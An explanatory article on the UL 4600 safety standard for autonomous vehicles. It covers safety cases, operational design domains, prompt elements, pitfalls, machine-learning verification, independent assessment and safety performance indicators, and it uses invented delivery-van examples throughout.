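# UL 4600: Safety Cases for Autonomous Vehicles and Other Autonomous Products

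## The safety case that UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging whether the developer of a self-driving vehicle has argued convincingly that the vehicle is safe. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit organisation that writes safety standards, published it on April 1, 2020 as the *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*. It applies to cars, trucks and other machines that operate without human supervision. To conform, a developer must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a given use in a given environment. The standard lists what the safety case must address and how assessors should check it. It contains no driving test and leaves the choice of sensors, software and design process to the developer.

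### Origins and editions

In March 2018, a prototype Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the first recorded traffic death involving an autonomous vehicle. On April 26, Mike Wagner, chief executive of the autonomous-systems safety company Edge Case Research, gave a talk on the state of self-driving development at a UL event. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that Deborah Prince, a standards programme manager at UL, began talking with Wagner after the event about writing a standard.

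Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who was then also chief technology officer of Edge Case Research, wrote the original proposal (Koopman, 2022, *The UL 4600 Guidebook*). A panel of 31 experts debated it, received hundreds of outside comments and voted to approve the result. The panel included members from self-driving developers (Argo AI, Aurora, Uber), the carmaker Nissan, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, the US Department of Transportation and several universities. The December 2019 voting draft, which UL (2019) released for personal use, is still free to read and differs from the first edition only in minor ways.

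The second edition appeared on March 15, 2022. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) lists revised requirements for safety cases, hazards, sensors and object tracking, along with a new provision for letting occupants out safely on demand. The most substantial change was to the independent assessor's role. Under the first edition, the assessor mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable. Koopman explains that the assessor now also examines its technical substance.

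UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* reports that UL had started work on a separate standard for trucks, UL 4600-2, but its panel concluded that automated trucks and cars differ too little to need two documents. The third edition, published on March 17, 2023, therefore added trucking examples to the existing text. No fourth edition had appeared by August 2026, when the standards catalogue GlobalSpec still listed the 2023 edition as the newest. UL expected in 2020 to update the standard about once a year, but the pace has slowed considerably.

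### Claims, arguments and evidence

UL 4600 takes its definition of a safety case from Def Stan 00-56, a British defence standard (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). The definition calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for one application in one environment. A safety case for a robotaxi in Phoenix therefore does not show that the same car is safe in a Boston winter. Aviation, rail and nuclear engineers have long used safety cases, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) now proposes them for general AI systems.

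A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "System avoids pedestrians" (Koopman, 2021). An argument gives the reason to believe the claim, here that the vehicle detects pedestrians and manoeuvres around them. Evidence, such as test results, analyses and simulations, supports the argument. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) express the three parts as questions: what does safe mean, why do we think it's safe, and where's the data? Most claims are too broad to test directly, so the developer divides them into sub-claims until each one is narrow enough to settle with evidence.

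UL 4600 calls whatever the safety case covers the "item". UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) defines the item as the vehicle plus all other support that contributes to safety. If a car depends on a route planner in a data centre, or on depot staff who wipe its sensors each night, the planner and the wiping are part of the item. A developer cannot disregard a failure in either just because it happened outside the vehicle.

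The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the item is designed to operate, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day. Narrowing the ODD is a legitimate way to reduce risk, but it adds work to the safety case. UL (2023) gives the example of a developer who excludes snow. Snow can still fall unexpectedly during a trip, so the safety case has to show that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane. It also has to provide evidence that snow is rare enough in the city where the vehicle operates for the added risk of those stops to be acceptable.

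In UL 4600, an item is "safe" if the risk remaining after all precautions is acceptable as the safety case defines it. The standard sets no level of risk, so the developer proposes both the acceptable level and the proof that the item meets it.

### A worked illustration: mud on a camera

The following example is an invention, and its numbers describe no real vehicle. A driverless delivery van travels at up to 15 metres per second (54 km/h). It has a forward camera, a radar and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A truck ahead throws mud over the camera. The part of the safety case that deals with this event might have the following shape:

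- Top claim: when mud covers the camera, the van stops before it reaches any stationary obstacle in its lane.
  - Sub-claim on detection: the software registers the blocked camera within 0.5 seconds. Evidence: tests with wet and dry mud, in thick and thin layers, by day and by night.
  - Sub-claim on fallback behaviour: the software then discards the camera's images and brakes in its lane, relying on lidar and radar, which detect obstacles up to 60 metres ahead. Evidence: track tests with the camera covered, and measurements of sensor range in rain.
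  - Sub-claim on time to stop: from full speed the van comes to a standstill in 5 seconds, over 37.5 metres. Evidence: brake measurements with a full load on a wet road.

The argument joins the sub-claims by adding up the van's stopping distance. The van travels 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres in the half second before the software reacts, then another 37.5 metres while braking, for a total of 45 metres. Lidar and radar have a range of 60 metres, so even if an obstacle comes into range at the moment the mud lands, the van stops 15 metres short of it.

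Now suppose the engineers tested detection only with thick mud, which blacks out the picture, and never with a thin wet film, which blurs it. The brake measurements and track tests are still valid, but they cover only what happens after the software registers the problem. The calculation allows at most 1.5 seconds for detection, because 15 × 1.5 + 37.5 = 60, and nobody knows whether the software would take one second or ten to register a thin film. The top claim may still be true, but the developer can no longer justify it, because it depends on all three branches of the argument and only two are sound.

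The obvious fix is to run the missing tests. The engineers could also narrow the ODD by limiting the van to 10 metres per second. At that speed, the same brakes stop it in about 17 metres, which leaves more than four seconds for detection. The engineers would still have to test the thin film, but the van could pass more easily.

Even with all its evidence in place, this tree omits the hazard that a van creates by standing in a traffic lane. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, and Koopman and Widen observe that a vehicle that stops to avoid a crash can add to the danger by holding up a fire engine. The safety case therefore needs a further sub-claim that such stops are rare and short enough to be acceptable. To help developers catch such omissions, UL 4600 provides long lists of topics to consider, called prompt elements.

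### Goal-based and technology-neutral

A more traditional rule for the same hazard might require every driverless vehicle to carry a lidar, or to pass a test in which a technician sprays a fixed amount of mud on each camera. An inspector can apply such rules in an afternoon, and a manufacturer knows beforehand what counts as passing. But the first rule would ban a vehicle with self-cleaning cameras and no lidar, however safe it was, and a vehicle could pass the second and still fail in thicker mud. The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards take this traditional form, and Koopman and Widen describe them as specific tests for specific features, mostly on conventional vehicles. UL also has a more specific standard, UL 4740, which evaluates whether lidar units withstand conditions such as dirt, according to UL Standards & Engagement.

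UL 4600 is goal-based. It specifies what the developer must show but not how to show it. It is also technology-neutral, and Prince told Mobility Engineering Tech that it does not require anyone to use lidar. The reason was partly practical, since in 2020 the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it, and a detailed rule could have locked in a design that engineers were about to abandon. The standard does require a few specific documents, such as a log of hazards, but it accepts any reasonable method of finding those hazards. Koopman said, "We're standardizing the safety case," and developers have little latitude in how they present the argument.

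The standard's flexibility makes a safety case harder to write. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division and a member of the panel, said that "you can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it." Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, similarly criticize the standard for giving criteria for judging a safety case but neither a process nor requirements for constructing its argument. They propose a structure with separate arguments about the product, the development process, compliance with laws and standards, the context, and the soundness of the reasoning. The lack of guidance may be tolerable for a company with experienced safety engineers, but a newcomer has much more to work out.

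### What the ISO standards contribute

Carmakers already follow safety standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and they can use much of the resulting work directly in a UL 4600 safety case. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the vehicle is exposed to it and how well people can control it. The rating determines an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which governs the precautions required. In the van example, ISO 26262 would cover a camera whose circuitry fails or a brake controller that crashes.

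A camera covered in mud still works as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards like this, which arise without any malfunction. Their causes are gaps in the specification, where nobody thought of thin wet mud, or limits in performance, where a sensor cannot see through it. The standard explicitly excludes faults, which ISO 26262 covers.

A third document, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the whole automated driving system. It offers guidance on design, testing and the period after release for vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 of the engineering society SAE's scale. A Level 3 vehicle drives itself but may need a human to take over, while a Level 4 vehicle needs no human within its ODD.

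UL 4600 lets a developer cite conformance with these standards to support a claim, but does not require their use. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes UL 4600 as an umbrella under which most teams will place either ISO 26262 or the American military standard MIL-STD-882. In the van's safety case, records from ISO 26262 work could support the sub-claim about braking, and ISO 21448 tests could support the one about detection.

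Conformance with the ISO standards is not enough, however, most clearly because of how they treat risk. As Koopman and Widen describe industry practice under ISO 26262, engineers examine hazards one at a time and call the vehicle safe when no single hazard carries an unreasonable risk. Nothing explicitly requires them to add the risks up, even though a hundred small risks, each tolerable alone, may be intolerable together. UL 4600 judges the overall risk of the item and highly recommends adding up the individual risks. It also counts damage to property, animals and the environment as losses, whereas ISO 26262 counts harm to people. In addition, the ISO 26262 rating for controllability is a poor fit for a vehicle that has no driver to control it.

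ISO/TS 5083 comes closer to UL 4600. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, note that ISO/TS 5083 has its own concept of a safety case and covers monitoring after release, and they recommend using the two together. But a developer who has followed all three ISO documents must still show that the results fit together. For example, the team that measured detection time may have assumed a speed of 10 metres per second while the braking team assumed 15, and each could still have conformed to its own standard. Following UL 4600 may not be enough either, since UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes its own requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

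### Where human supervision falls outside the standard

UL 4600 covers operation without human supervision, including in disorderly places. UL's examples include a car that must park in an open field among cows and hay bales, and a fire scene where crowds, hoses and falling debris fill the street and injured people are calling for a ride to hospital. The vehicle need not provide full service in such places, but its developer must either argue that the risk there is acceptable or exclude them from the ODD and justify the exclusion.

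UL 4600 does not cover whether a human can take over driving safely. Suppose a vehicle is designed to give a qualified driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control. The standard covers the failure if the vehicle hands over after six seconds, or if a defect disables the brake pedal at the moment of transfer. It does not cover whether ten seconds is long enough for the driver to look up, understand the road and steer. Similarly, for remote driving, it covers the vehicle's response to a remote operator's commands and the data the vehicle sends back, but not whether a person at a distant screen can drive it safely. ISO 21448 includes remote operation where it can lead to hazards, so developers can look there for part of what UL 4600 leaves out.

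The exclusion also covers road tests of prototypes, to the extent that the safety argument relies on a human supervisor. Uber's car in Tempe was such a prototype, with a safety driver behind the wheel. A developer could fully conform to UL 4600 without showing whether that driver would have reacted in time.

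## Prompt elements, pitfalls and machine learning

### How a clause is laid out

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement and then lists prompt elements, the topics that the safety case has to consider to meet it. According to Mobility Engineering Tech, these topics range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. Fratrik and Nneji summarized the idea with the hashtag "#DidYouThinkofThat?" Koopman compared the approach to a standard that helps manufacturers of infusion pumps avoid overlooking hazards.

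A prompt element names a topic and leaves the answer open. For the tyre treads, one developer might show that the vehicle's lidar picks out anything taller than ten centimetres. Another might show that the vehicle can drive over a tread at full speed without losing control. Every prompt element carries one of four grades, which determine how much freedom the developer has to leave it out:

- Mandatory: the safety case must address the element, without exception.
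- Required: the safety case must address the element unless it is inherently incompatible with the item, as a prompt about lidar would be for a van that has none. The developer must record the reason.
- Highly recommended: the developer should address the element but may deviate for other reasons too, and must record the rationale.
- Recommended: the element is a suggestion, and the developer may leave it out without explanation.

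Adding up all the item's risks, as described in the previous section, is a highly recommended element. Koopman and Widen cite it as 6.1.1.3.a, the first entry in the highly recommended list under clause 6.1.1. A developer who does not add up the risks can still conform, but has to write down why, perhaps because nobody can credibly quantify some of them. An assessor can then dispute that reason, which would be much harder if the developer had never mentioned the subject.

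In the mud example, the engineers would probably have gone back to the track to test a thin wet film if they had read a line about partly obscured sensors. The lists are most useful when a developer is able to deal with a hazard but has not thought of it.

### Excluding a hazard from the ODD

A developer can deal with many prompt elements by excluding the conditions they describe from the ODD. UL 4600 requires the developer to make each exclusion explicit and to argue that it does not itself create an unacceptable risk. The standard does not assume lane markings or orderly traffic, so a safety case that does not mention places without them has not excluded those places.

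An exclusion can still leave the developer with a lot of work, as UL's snow example from the previous section shows. Suppose dispatchers keep the delivery van at the depot whenever snow is forecast. The developer still has to show that the van can stop in its lane when it meets unforecast snow, and that such stops are rare enough.

To stop in its lane, the van has to recognize the snow, follow the lane after snow has hidden the markings, and brake on a slippery surface without sliding into the car ahead. By excluding snow, the developer avoids having to show that the van can finish a delivery in it, but still has to do a good deal of winter testing.

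Comparing weather records with the forecasts for the same days could show how often surprise snow falls. The developer could then use that frequency to estimate risk. In an invented example, surprise snow catches each van once a year, one in-lane stop in 2,000 leads to an injury, and a van covers 80,000 kilometres a year. The stops then add one injury per 160 million kilometres. If the safety case accepts one injury per 4 million kilometres overall, the stops account for 2.5 per cent of the accepted rate. In a city with twelve surprise snowfalls a year, they would account for 30 per cent, and the developer might have to make the van capable of driving in snow after all.

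Even this calculation is incomplete, because it treats each stop as a separate event, but snow reaches a whole district at once. A fleet of 200 vans might all stop in traffic lanes within a few minutes and block ambulances that one stopped van would barely delay.

UL's other example concerns unpaved roads without lane markings. The developer excludes them by leaving them off the map and by geo-fencing, which confines the vehicle to an approved area of the map. But a paved road can lose its markings overnight when a crew begins to resurface it, and traffic may keep using it for weeks. The risk lies in the delay between the roadworks and the map update, so the developer also has to argue in the safety case that it identifies these roads quickly, with evidence of how fast the mapping team learns of roadworks.

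### Pitfalls

Besides hazards, the prompt lists contain pitfalls, which are known mistakes in design or reasoning. Safety engineers knew many of the mistakes in reasoning before the standard existed. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) collected lessons from credible and faulty safety arguments they had seen, mostly for ground vehicles. The paper was published a year before the first edition of UL 4600 and does not use the standard's wording, but it explains why tempting arguments fail in more detail than a prompt list can.

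One such argument is that a vehicle is safe because it meets a recognized safety standard. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) reply in *Pitfall* that the standard's domain, scope and level of integrity must also suit the product. Every passenger car sold in the United States must comply with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, but these focus on mechanical and electrical matters and are not enough for a safety case that must cover software. A carmaker's internal guidelines raise a further problem because outsiders have not scrutinized them. The carmaker could repair the argument by mapping its guidelines to a public standard and showing that they cover the same material.

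The same reasoning applies to tools. Some developers cite their use of AUTOSAR, a common software framework for cars, as evidence that their software is safe. Koopman and colleagues write that its use has "essentially no predictive power" for system safety. A developer who wrote "we conform to UL 4600, therefore the van is safe" would make the same mistake.

Another tempting argument, known as "proven in use", is that a component will work safely in a new vehicle because it has worked safely for years. Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose maiden flight failed in 1996. Its engineers had reused an inertial navigation system because of its good record on Ariane 4, although that record did not show that the system would work on a different rocket. To avoid having to qualify the component again, they left in place a software function that Ariane 4 had used but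 Ariane 5 did not need, and this contributed to the failure.

A component's record in cars can mislead even when the road and the component stay the same, because a human driver has been protecting the component. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, discuss automatic emergency braking on curves where the driver cannot see far ahead. In an invented example, 30 metres of road are visible on such a bend, and the tyres would grip at up to 20 metres per second. The braking system takes half a second to react, then slows the car by 6 metres per second each second. Cautious drivers take the bend at 12 metres per second. At that speed the system needs 6 metres to react and 12 to brake, so it can stop the car within the visible 30. A driverless car travelling at 20 metres per second would need 10 metres to react and 33 to brake, so it would hit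 a stationary obstacle that came into view 30 metres ahead. Years of data from human drivers would not reveal this weakness, because the drivers slowed down before the system had to act.

Drivers also compensate for faults in the rest of the vehicle. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) warns developers against assuming that a car's conventional parts will limit their own worst malfunctions without help from the autonomy software. It lists defects that owners have encountered in production cars, including uncommanded acceleration, lagging brakes and a drivetrain that reports the opposite direction of travel. A driver who feels the car surge forward can brake or shift into neutral. In a driverless car, the developer has to show that the software will detect the surge and respond in time.

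### Why learned functions resist ordinary verification

Engineers usually verify safety-critical software one requirement at a time. They write down what a function must do, trace that requirement to the code that implements it, and test the code. This method suits the van's brakes. "Stop from 15 metres per second within 37.5 metres on a wet road" is a complete requirement, and a successful test at 15 metres per second is good evidence of how the brakes will perform at 14.

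"Detect pedestrians" is a much harder requirement to work with. Nobody can fully define how a pedestrian looks to a camera, allowing for costumes, umbrellas and people carrying mattresses. Engineers instead train a neural network on labelled images, which largely replace the specification. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights together, so an engineer tracing the requirement won't find a part of the code that deals with umbrellas. A correct answer on one image also doesn't guarantee a correct answer on a slightly different one.

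MITRE's *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles from Design to Deployment* (2021) states that engineers can trace hazards through antilock brakes with the methods of ISO 26262 or MIL-STD-882, but that these methods do not work well for neural networks, which are hard to characterize. Mudunuri and colleagues identify the probabilistic behaviour of machine learning as a source of the difficulty. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) discusses a survey by Salay and Czarnecki of the gaps that appear when engineers apply the process requirements of ISO 26262 to learned components. To help close these gaps, the paper proposes that developers declare how well a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, and set rules for rejecting inputs unlike those in its training data.

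Traditional machine learning assumes that the mix of inputs in use will match the mix in the training set. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that the resulting algorithms break down when the mix changes, as it inevitably does in real use. For example, if a city fills up with rental scooters, a pedestrian detector can become less reliable even though its software hasn't changed.

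Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that software satisfies a property, would avoid some of these problems. However, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of systems that learn to plan a route through traffic directly from sensor data, finds that most published work reports better benchmark results but offers no formal guarantees. According to the review, practical vehicles will probably need additional mechanisms that monitor or constrain the learned planner while it runs. In the van, a simple program could brake whenever the lidar detects a solid object within stopping distance. Engineers could verify that program with ordinary methods, but it would not brake for objects that the lidar misses.

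### What UL 4600 asks about machine learning

UL told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that in UL 4600 it recognizes the challenge machine learning poses for product safety. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard covers validation of any function that relies on machine learning. Sections 8.3 to 8.5 of the 2019 voting draft contain the claims about sensing, perception and machine learning. UL Standards & Engagement notes that the second edition revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking, so developers working from the free draft should compare those clauses with the current text.

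The third edition covers the effects of inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete or biased data, including training data, test data, other validation data and field reports. Errors in test data can hide errors in training data. Suppose the people who label the van's images routinely overlook pedestrians behind the glass of bus shelters. The network learns to ignore such pedestrians. If the same people label the test images, the network is scored as correct when it misses them. It can score almost perfectly even though the van may drive towards someone stepping out of a shelter. The developer needs an independent check of the labels to find the error, because further tests against the same labels would repeat it.

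To support the claim that perception performs acceptably, the draft requires the developer to use at least the false negative rate (how often the system misses a real object) and the false positive rate (how often it registers an object that is not there). *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the developer may add "other relevant metrics". The draft prescribes no particular perception test, and UL sets no pass mark for either rate.

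Engineers need both rates because they can usually improve one at the expense of the other. If they set the van to brake for fainter signs of a pedestrian, it misses fewer people but brakes more often for shadows, and each needless stop risks a collision from behind. The safety case has to justify the balance and make clear what the rates measure. At ten images a second, a network with a 1 per cent miss rate might miss each pedestrian for an occasional tenth of a second, which is probably harmless, or it might detect 99 pedestrians in every image and never detect the hundredth.

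Averages can hide bias in the same way. If a network misses 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test, its false negative rate is 1 per cent. But if 50 of those pedestrians use wheelchairs and the network misses 40 of them, the rate is 80 per cent for wheelchair users and 0.6 per cent for everyone else. More images of wheelchair users would help with training, but the developer also needs them for testing. Even if the network had detected all 50, the developer could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 6 per cent of wheelchair users. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the developer would need to test about 300 wheelchair users without a miss.

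Simulation can supply rare cases cheaply and without endangering anyone, but UL 4600 calls on developers to consider the effects of imprecise, inaccurate or incomplete simulation models. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, another blog post from 2019, explains that even with a highly accurate simulator, engineers must still choose which scenarios to simulate, and they will leave out edge cases they do not know about. A developer who cites a million simulated kilometres should therefore also explain where the scenarios came from and why they are likely to include the dangerous ones.

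Retraining falls under the standard's life cycle provisions, which cover managing engineering data, qualifying tools, updates, and changes in the objects and behaviour that a vehicle encounters. An update to conventional software may change only one function, but retraining can change a network's response to any image. If a retrained network misses 80 of the 10,000 test pedestrians where the old one missed 100, its average has improved, but 30 of the 80 may be people the old network detected. If the safety case relied on the old network's results for a group such as children at school crossings, the developer has to check those results again before using them to support the new network. Fratrik and Nneji also list training data among the root causes that a developer may have to correct when field data contradict the safety case.

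These provisions specify what a developer should examine, but not how much data is enough or how to measure bias. This follows from the goal-based approach, but it also reflects the state of the field. In 2025 the National Academies found that safety-critical machine learning still needs new standards, regulations and testing methods.

### The box-ticking objection

The first edition of UL 4600 was 281 pages long and the third was 291, and most of those pages are lists. A critic could reasonably worry that developers will write a sentence for every prompt element and assessors will count the sentences, without anyone thinking very hard about the vehicle.

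MISRA C, a set of rules for writing safer C programs, has had a similar problem. Banks (2018), in *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case*, complained that too many quality inspectors apply the rules with a "tick-box mentality" and allow no deviations. Full compliance is generally infeasible for any sizeable project, and programmers who attempt it sometimes produce code more complicated than the code that broke the rules. The complaint carries some weight because Banks chaired the MISRA C working group. An assessor who refused every deviation from UL 4600 could similarly drive developers to pad the safety case with arguments about hazards their vehicle will never meet.

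Koopman answers complaints about the standard's length by saying that "you only have to do the stuff that matters", and *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* confirms that developers may leave out topics that do not apply. This should save much pointless writing, but deciding what applies also takes work, especially outside the car industry. UL wrote the prompts with light road vehicles in mind and did not try to separate those specific to road vehicles from the more general ones, so the maker of a warehouse robot has to sort them. A hurried team can also write "not applicable" without thinking. The duty to record a reason helps, because a colleague or assessor can read "not applicable, the van never drives at night" and ask whether it makes deliveries after dark in December.

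UL also says the lists are not exhaustive and expects design teams to add topics that suit their own item and ODD, so a developer who has addressed every printed prompt may not be finished. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the standard as a complete checklist, but the expectation is hard to enforce. An assessor can easily see that a team skipped a printed prompt, but noticing a hazard that appears on no list requires knowledge of the vehicle and where it will drive.

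The third edition describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", which limits what a developer can claim from conformance. UL was more positive when it published the first edition. Its statement, which appears in The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*, said that conformance "promotes more rigorous engineering" and that a safety case is only one of many parts of safety assurance. Whether the engineering becomes more rigorous depends heavily on how developers and assessors use the lists. The objection is strongest against a team that opens the standard after finishing its design and looks for evidence to file under each heading. Reading the prompts early gives a team the chance to change the sensors, the training data or the ODD in response to what it finds.

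## How a safety case is checked before and after release

### Confirmation bias

Engineers who have to argue that a vehicle is safe are likely to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency called confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, took up the problem after advising the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing safety cases as the remedy. Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) examined safety cases at length. In *NYTimes*, a 2014 thread on an engineers' mailing list, she added that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and that reviewers have the same bias as authors.

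The best-known example is the safety case for a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The safety case was recent and had concluded that the aircraft was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the loss, recounted in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the manufacturer wrote it without any help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. It left 40 per cent of the risks open or badly controlled, including the fatal one. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general were "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers argued that a machine was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. The review recommended renaming them "risk cases", but Haddon-Cave still considers the method invaluable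 when engineers use it properly.

Researchers who favour safety cases accept part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject the premise that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes*, was more sceptical and asked why the bias doesn't seriously impair civil aviation, where the US authorities let designated engineers, some employed by the manufacturer, approve technical data. Andrew Rae of the University of York, replying to Leveson, suggested experiments to find out which errors reviewers miss and whether an explicit argument helps them or makes them less vigilant.

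Leveson prefers a prescribed process because an applicant who must follow one does not choose which facts to show the regulator. UL 4600 partly limits this choice. Its prompt elements and pitfalls force developers to consider unwelcome topics, but developers still choose the evidence on each one. The standard therefore also requires that people assess the safety case and that it be tested against measurements after release.

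### Self-assessment and independent assessment

The development team checks its own safety case in the self-assessment. The team knows the vehicle better than anyone and can fix a weak argument quickly, but it is also likely to hold the same assumptions that made the argument weak. People outside the team examine the case in the independent assessment.

The first edition required only the self-assessment to examine the engineering in depth. According to Koopman, the second edition also required this of the independent assessor, who had previously been mainly an auditor. Haddon-Cave had criticized military audits for looking at process and neglecting substance. A former railway inspector made the same complaint to the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry, saying that audits "tended to chase paper trails".

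In the mud example from the first section, the engineers tested the van's blocked-camera detection only with thick mud. An auditor would accept the test report because it is filed under the right claim, but someone assessing the substance of the safety case should read the report and ask what happens when a thin wet film covers the camera.

The independent assessor may work for the developer, as long as the relationship is at arm's length. An assessor who reports to the manager responsible for the launch date would be unlikely to qualify. The developer can also hire an outside firm. The non-profit that publishes UL 4600 does not sell assessments, so it earns nothing from the developer's choice of assessor.

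There are practical reasons to let employees serve as assessors. A competent assessor needs to understand sensors, software and machine learning, and such people are scarce. Leveson made a similar point about government inspectors, writing that Norway had about 100 highly trained staff to check 105 offshore drilling installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. An employee can also watch the vehicle being tested and talk to the people who clean its sensors, whereas Haddon-Cave found that some of the consultants who wrote military safety cases might never have seen the aircraft.

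Hiring an outside adviser does not guarantee a sound safety case either. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Nimrod Review* found that QinetiQ shared responsibility for the failure.

### Confidentiality

UL 4600 does not require the developer to publish the safety case or show its technical content to any third party. As *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains, the assessment report states how far the developer has met the standard's requirements but does not reveal what is in the safety case.

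This leaves outsiders with very little information. A resident who learns that an employee approved the robotaxis on her street cannot tell whether the employee was free to refuse or whether the evidence was sound. Leveson raised a similar objection to safety cases for aircraft, arguing that proprietary details would keep the public from seeing them and prevent independent evaluation.

The main reply is that confidentiality makes candour easier. A useful safety case records its own weak points, and a developer who expected competitors and opposing lawyers to read them would be tempted to record fewer. The standard also doesn't stop a regulator, insurer or customer from demanding to see the case or insisting on an outside assessor. These are reasonable arguments for keeping the full document private, but the resident benefits only if someone with the power to demand access does so.

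A regulator could also check the results without publishing the whole argument. In Britain, TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* proposes that operators collect safety data and that a regulator compare the results with conventional driving and with the vehicle's own record. One purpose is to assess whether the vehicle complies with the safety case its manufacturer submitted for approval. UL 4600 requires developers to collect similar data, but for their own use.

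### What makes a metric a safety performance indicator

Even a good assessor can check a safety case only against what people know at the time. Some of its assumptions will turn out to be wrong on the road, and UL 4600 requires developers to look for the wrong ones with safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a metric, supported by evidence, that is compared with a threshold to test a claim in the safety case.

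The metric can describe the vehicle or the work of people around it, such as maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. "Supported by evidence" means that its values are measured, not calculated from theory. The threshold defines which values are acceptable. A camera that misses 1 per cent of objects may be good enough if the lidar detects them but dangerous if it doesn't, so the miss rate is not an SPI until the developer has worked out how many misses the rest of the vehicle can tolerate.

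Unlike an ordinary performance metric, or key performance indicator, an SPI is linked to a claim. Koopman and Kane give the example of a smooth ride through corners, which passengers value but which may have little to do with crashes. If a developer found that jerky cornering preceded loss of control, wrote a claim about it and set a threshold, the same measurement could become an SPI.

When the metric in a safety performance indicator (SPI) fails the comparison, the SPI is violated and the associated claim is false. But a claim can be false even when its SPI is not violated, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. A safety case is also so large that developers can feasibly attach SPIs to only some of its claims.

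### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts vehicle-level events that have already happened, such as collisions. A leading indicator gives warning before anyone is hurt, such as when one sensor misses a pedestrian that another detects, or when an emergency system activates unexpectedly. Ratiu and colleagues cite note 16.2.2.6.2 of UL 4600, under which it is unacceptable to rely on lagging indicators alone.

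The rule is sensible because a lagging indicator for serious injuries reveals a problem only after somebody has been seriously injured. These injuries are also rare, so a small fleet could drive for years before there was enough data to estimate their rate well, while the same fleet might produce thousands of missed detections in a month.

Leading indicators may not predict anything. The standard highly recommends that developers compare what the leading metrics predicted with what the lagging metrics later recorded, and recalibrate the leading metrics accordingly. Ratiu and colleagues propose a further alarm for cases where a loss occurs without any violation lower down in the safety case. For example, if a van hits a cyclist after a month in which every sensor metric was within its limits, the developer has learned that those metrics or limits were inadequate.

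### A worked example: unforecast snow

Suppose the delivery van's safety case excludes snow from the ODD and includes the claim that unforecast snow causes at most 1 in-lane stop per 10,000 trips. In its first 10,000 trips, the fleet records 4 such stops.

The developer first wants to know whether this could be bad luck. If stops occur independently at a constant average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count. For an average of λ stops, the probability of exactly k is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. With λ = 1, the probabilities are:

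| Stops in 10,000 trips | Probability if the true rate is 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.061 |
| 4 or more | 0.019 |

Four or more stops would therefore occur in about 1 in 50 such periods if the true rate were exactly 1, and less often if it were lower. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim. It does not mean the claim has a 1.9 per cent chance of being true, because that chance also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand, for example given the city's weather records. The true rate may also not be 4, since a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 10.2 stops per 10,000 trips.

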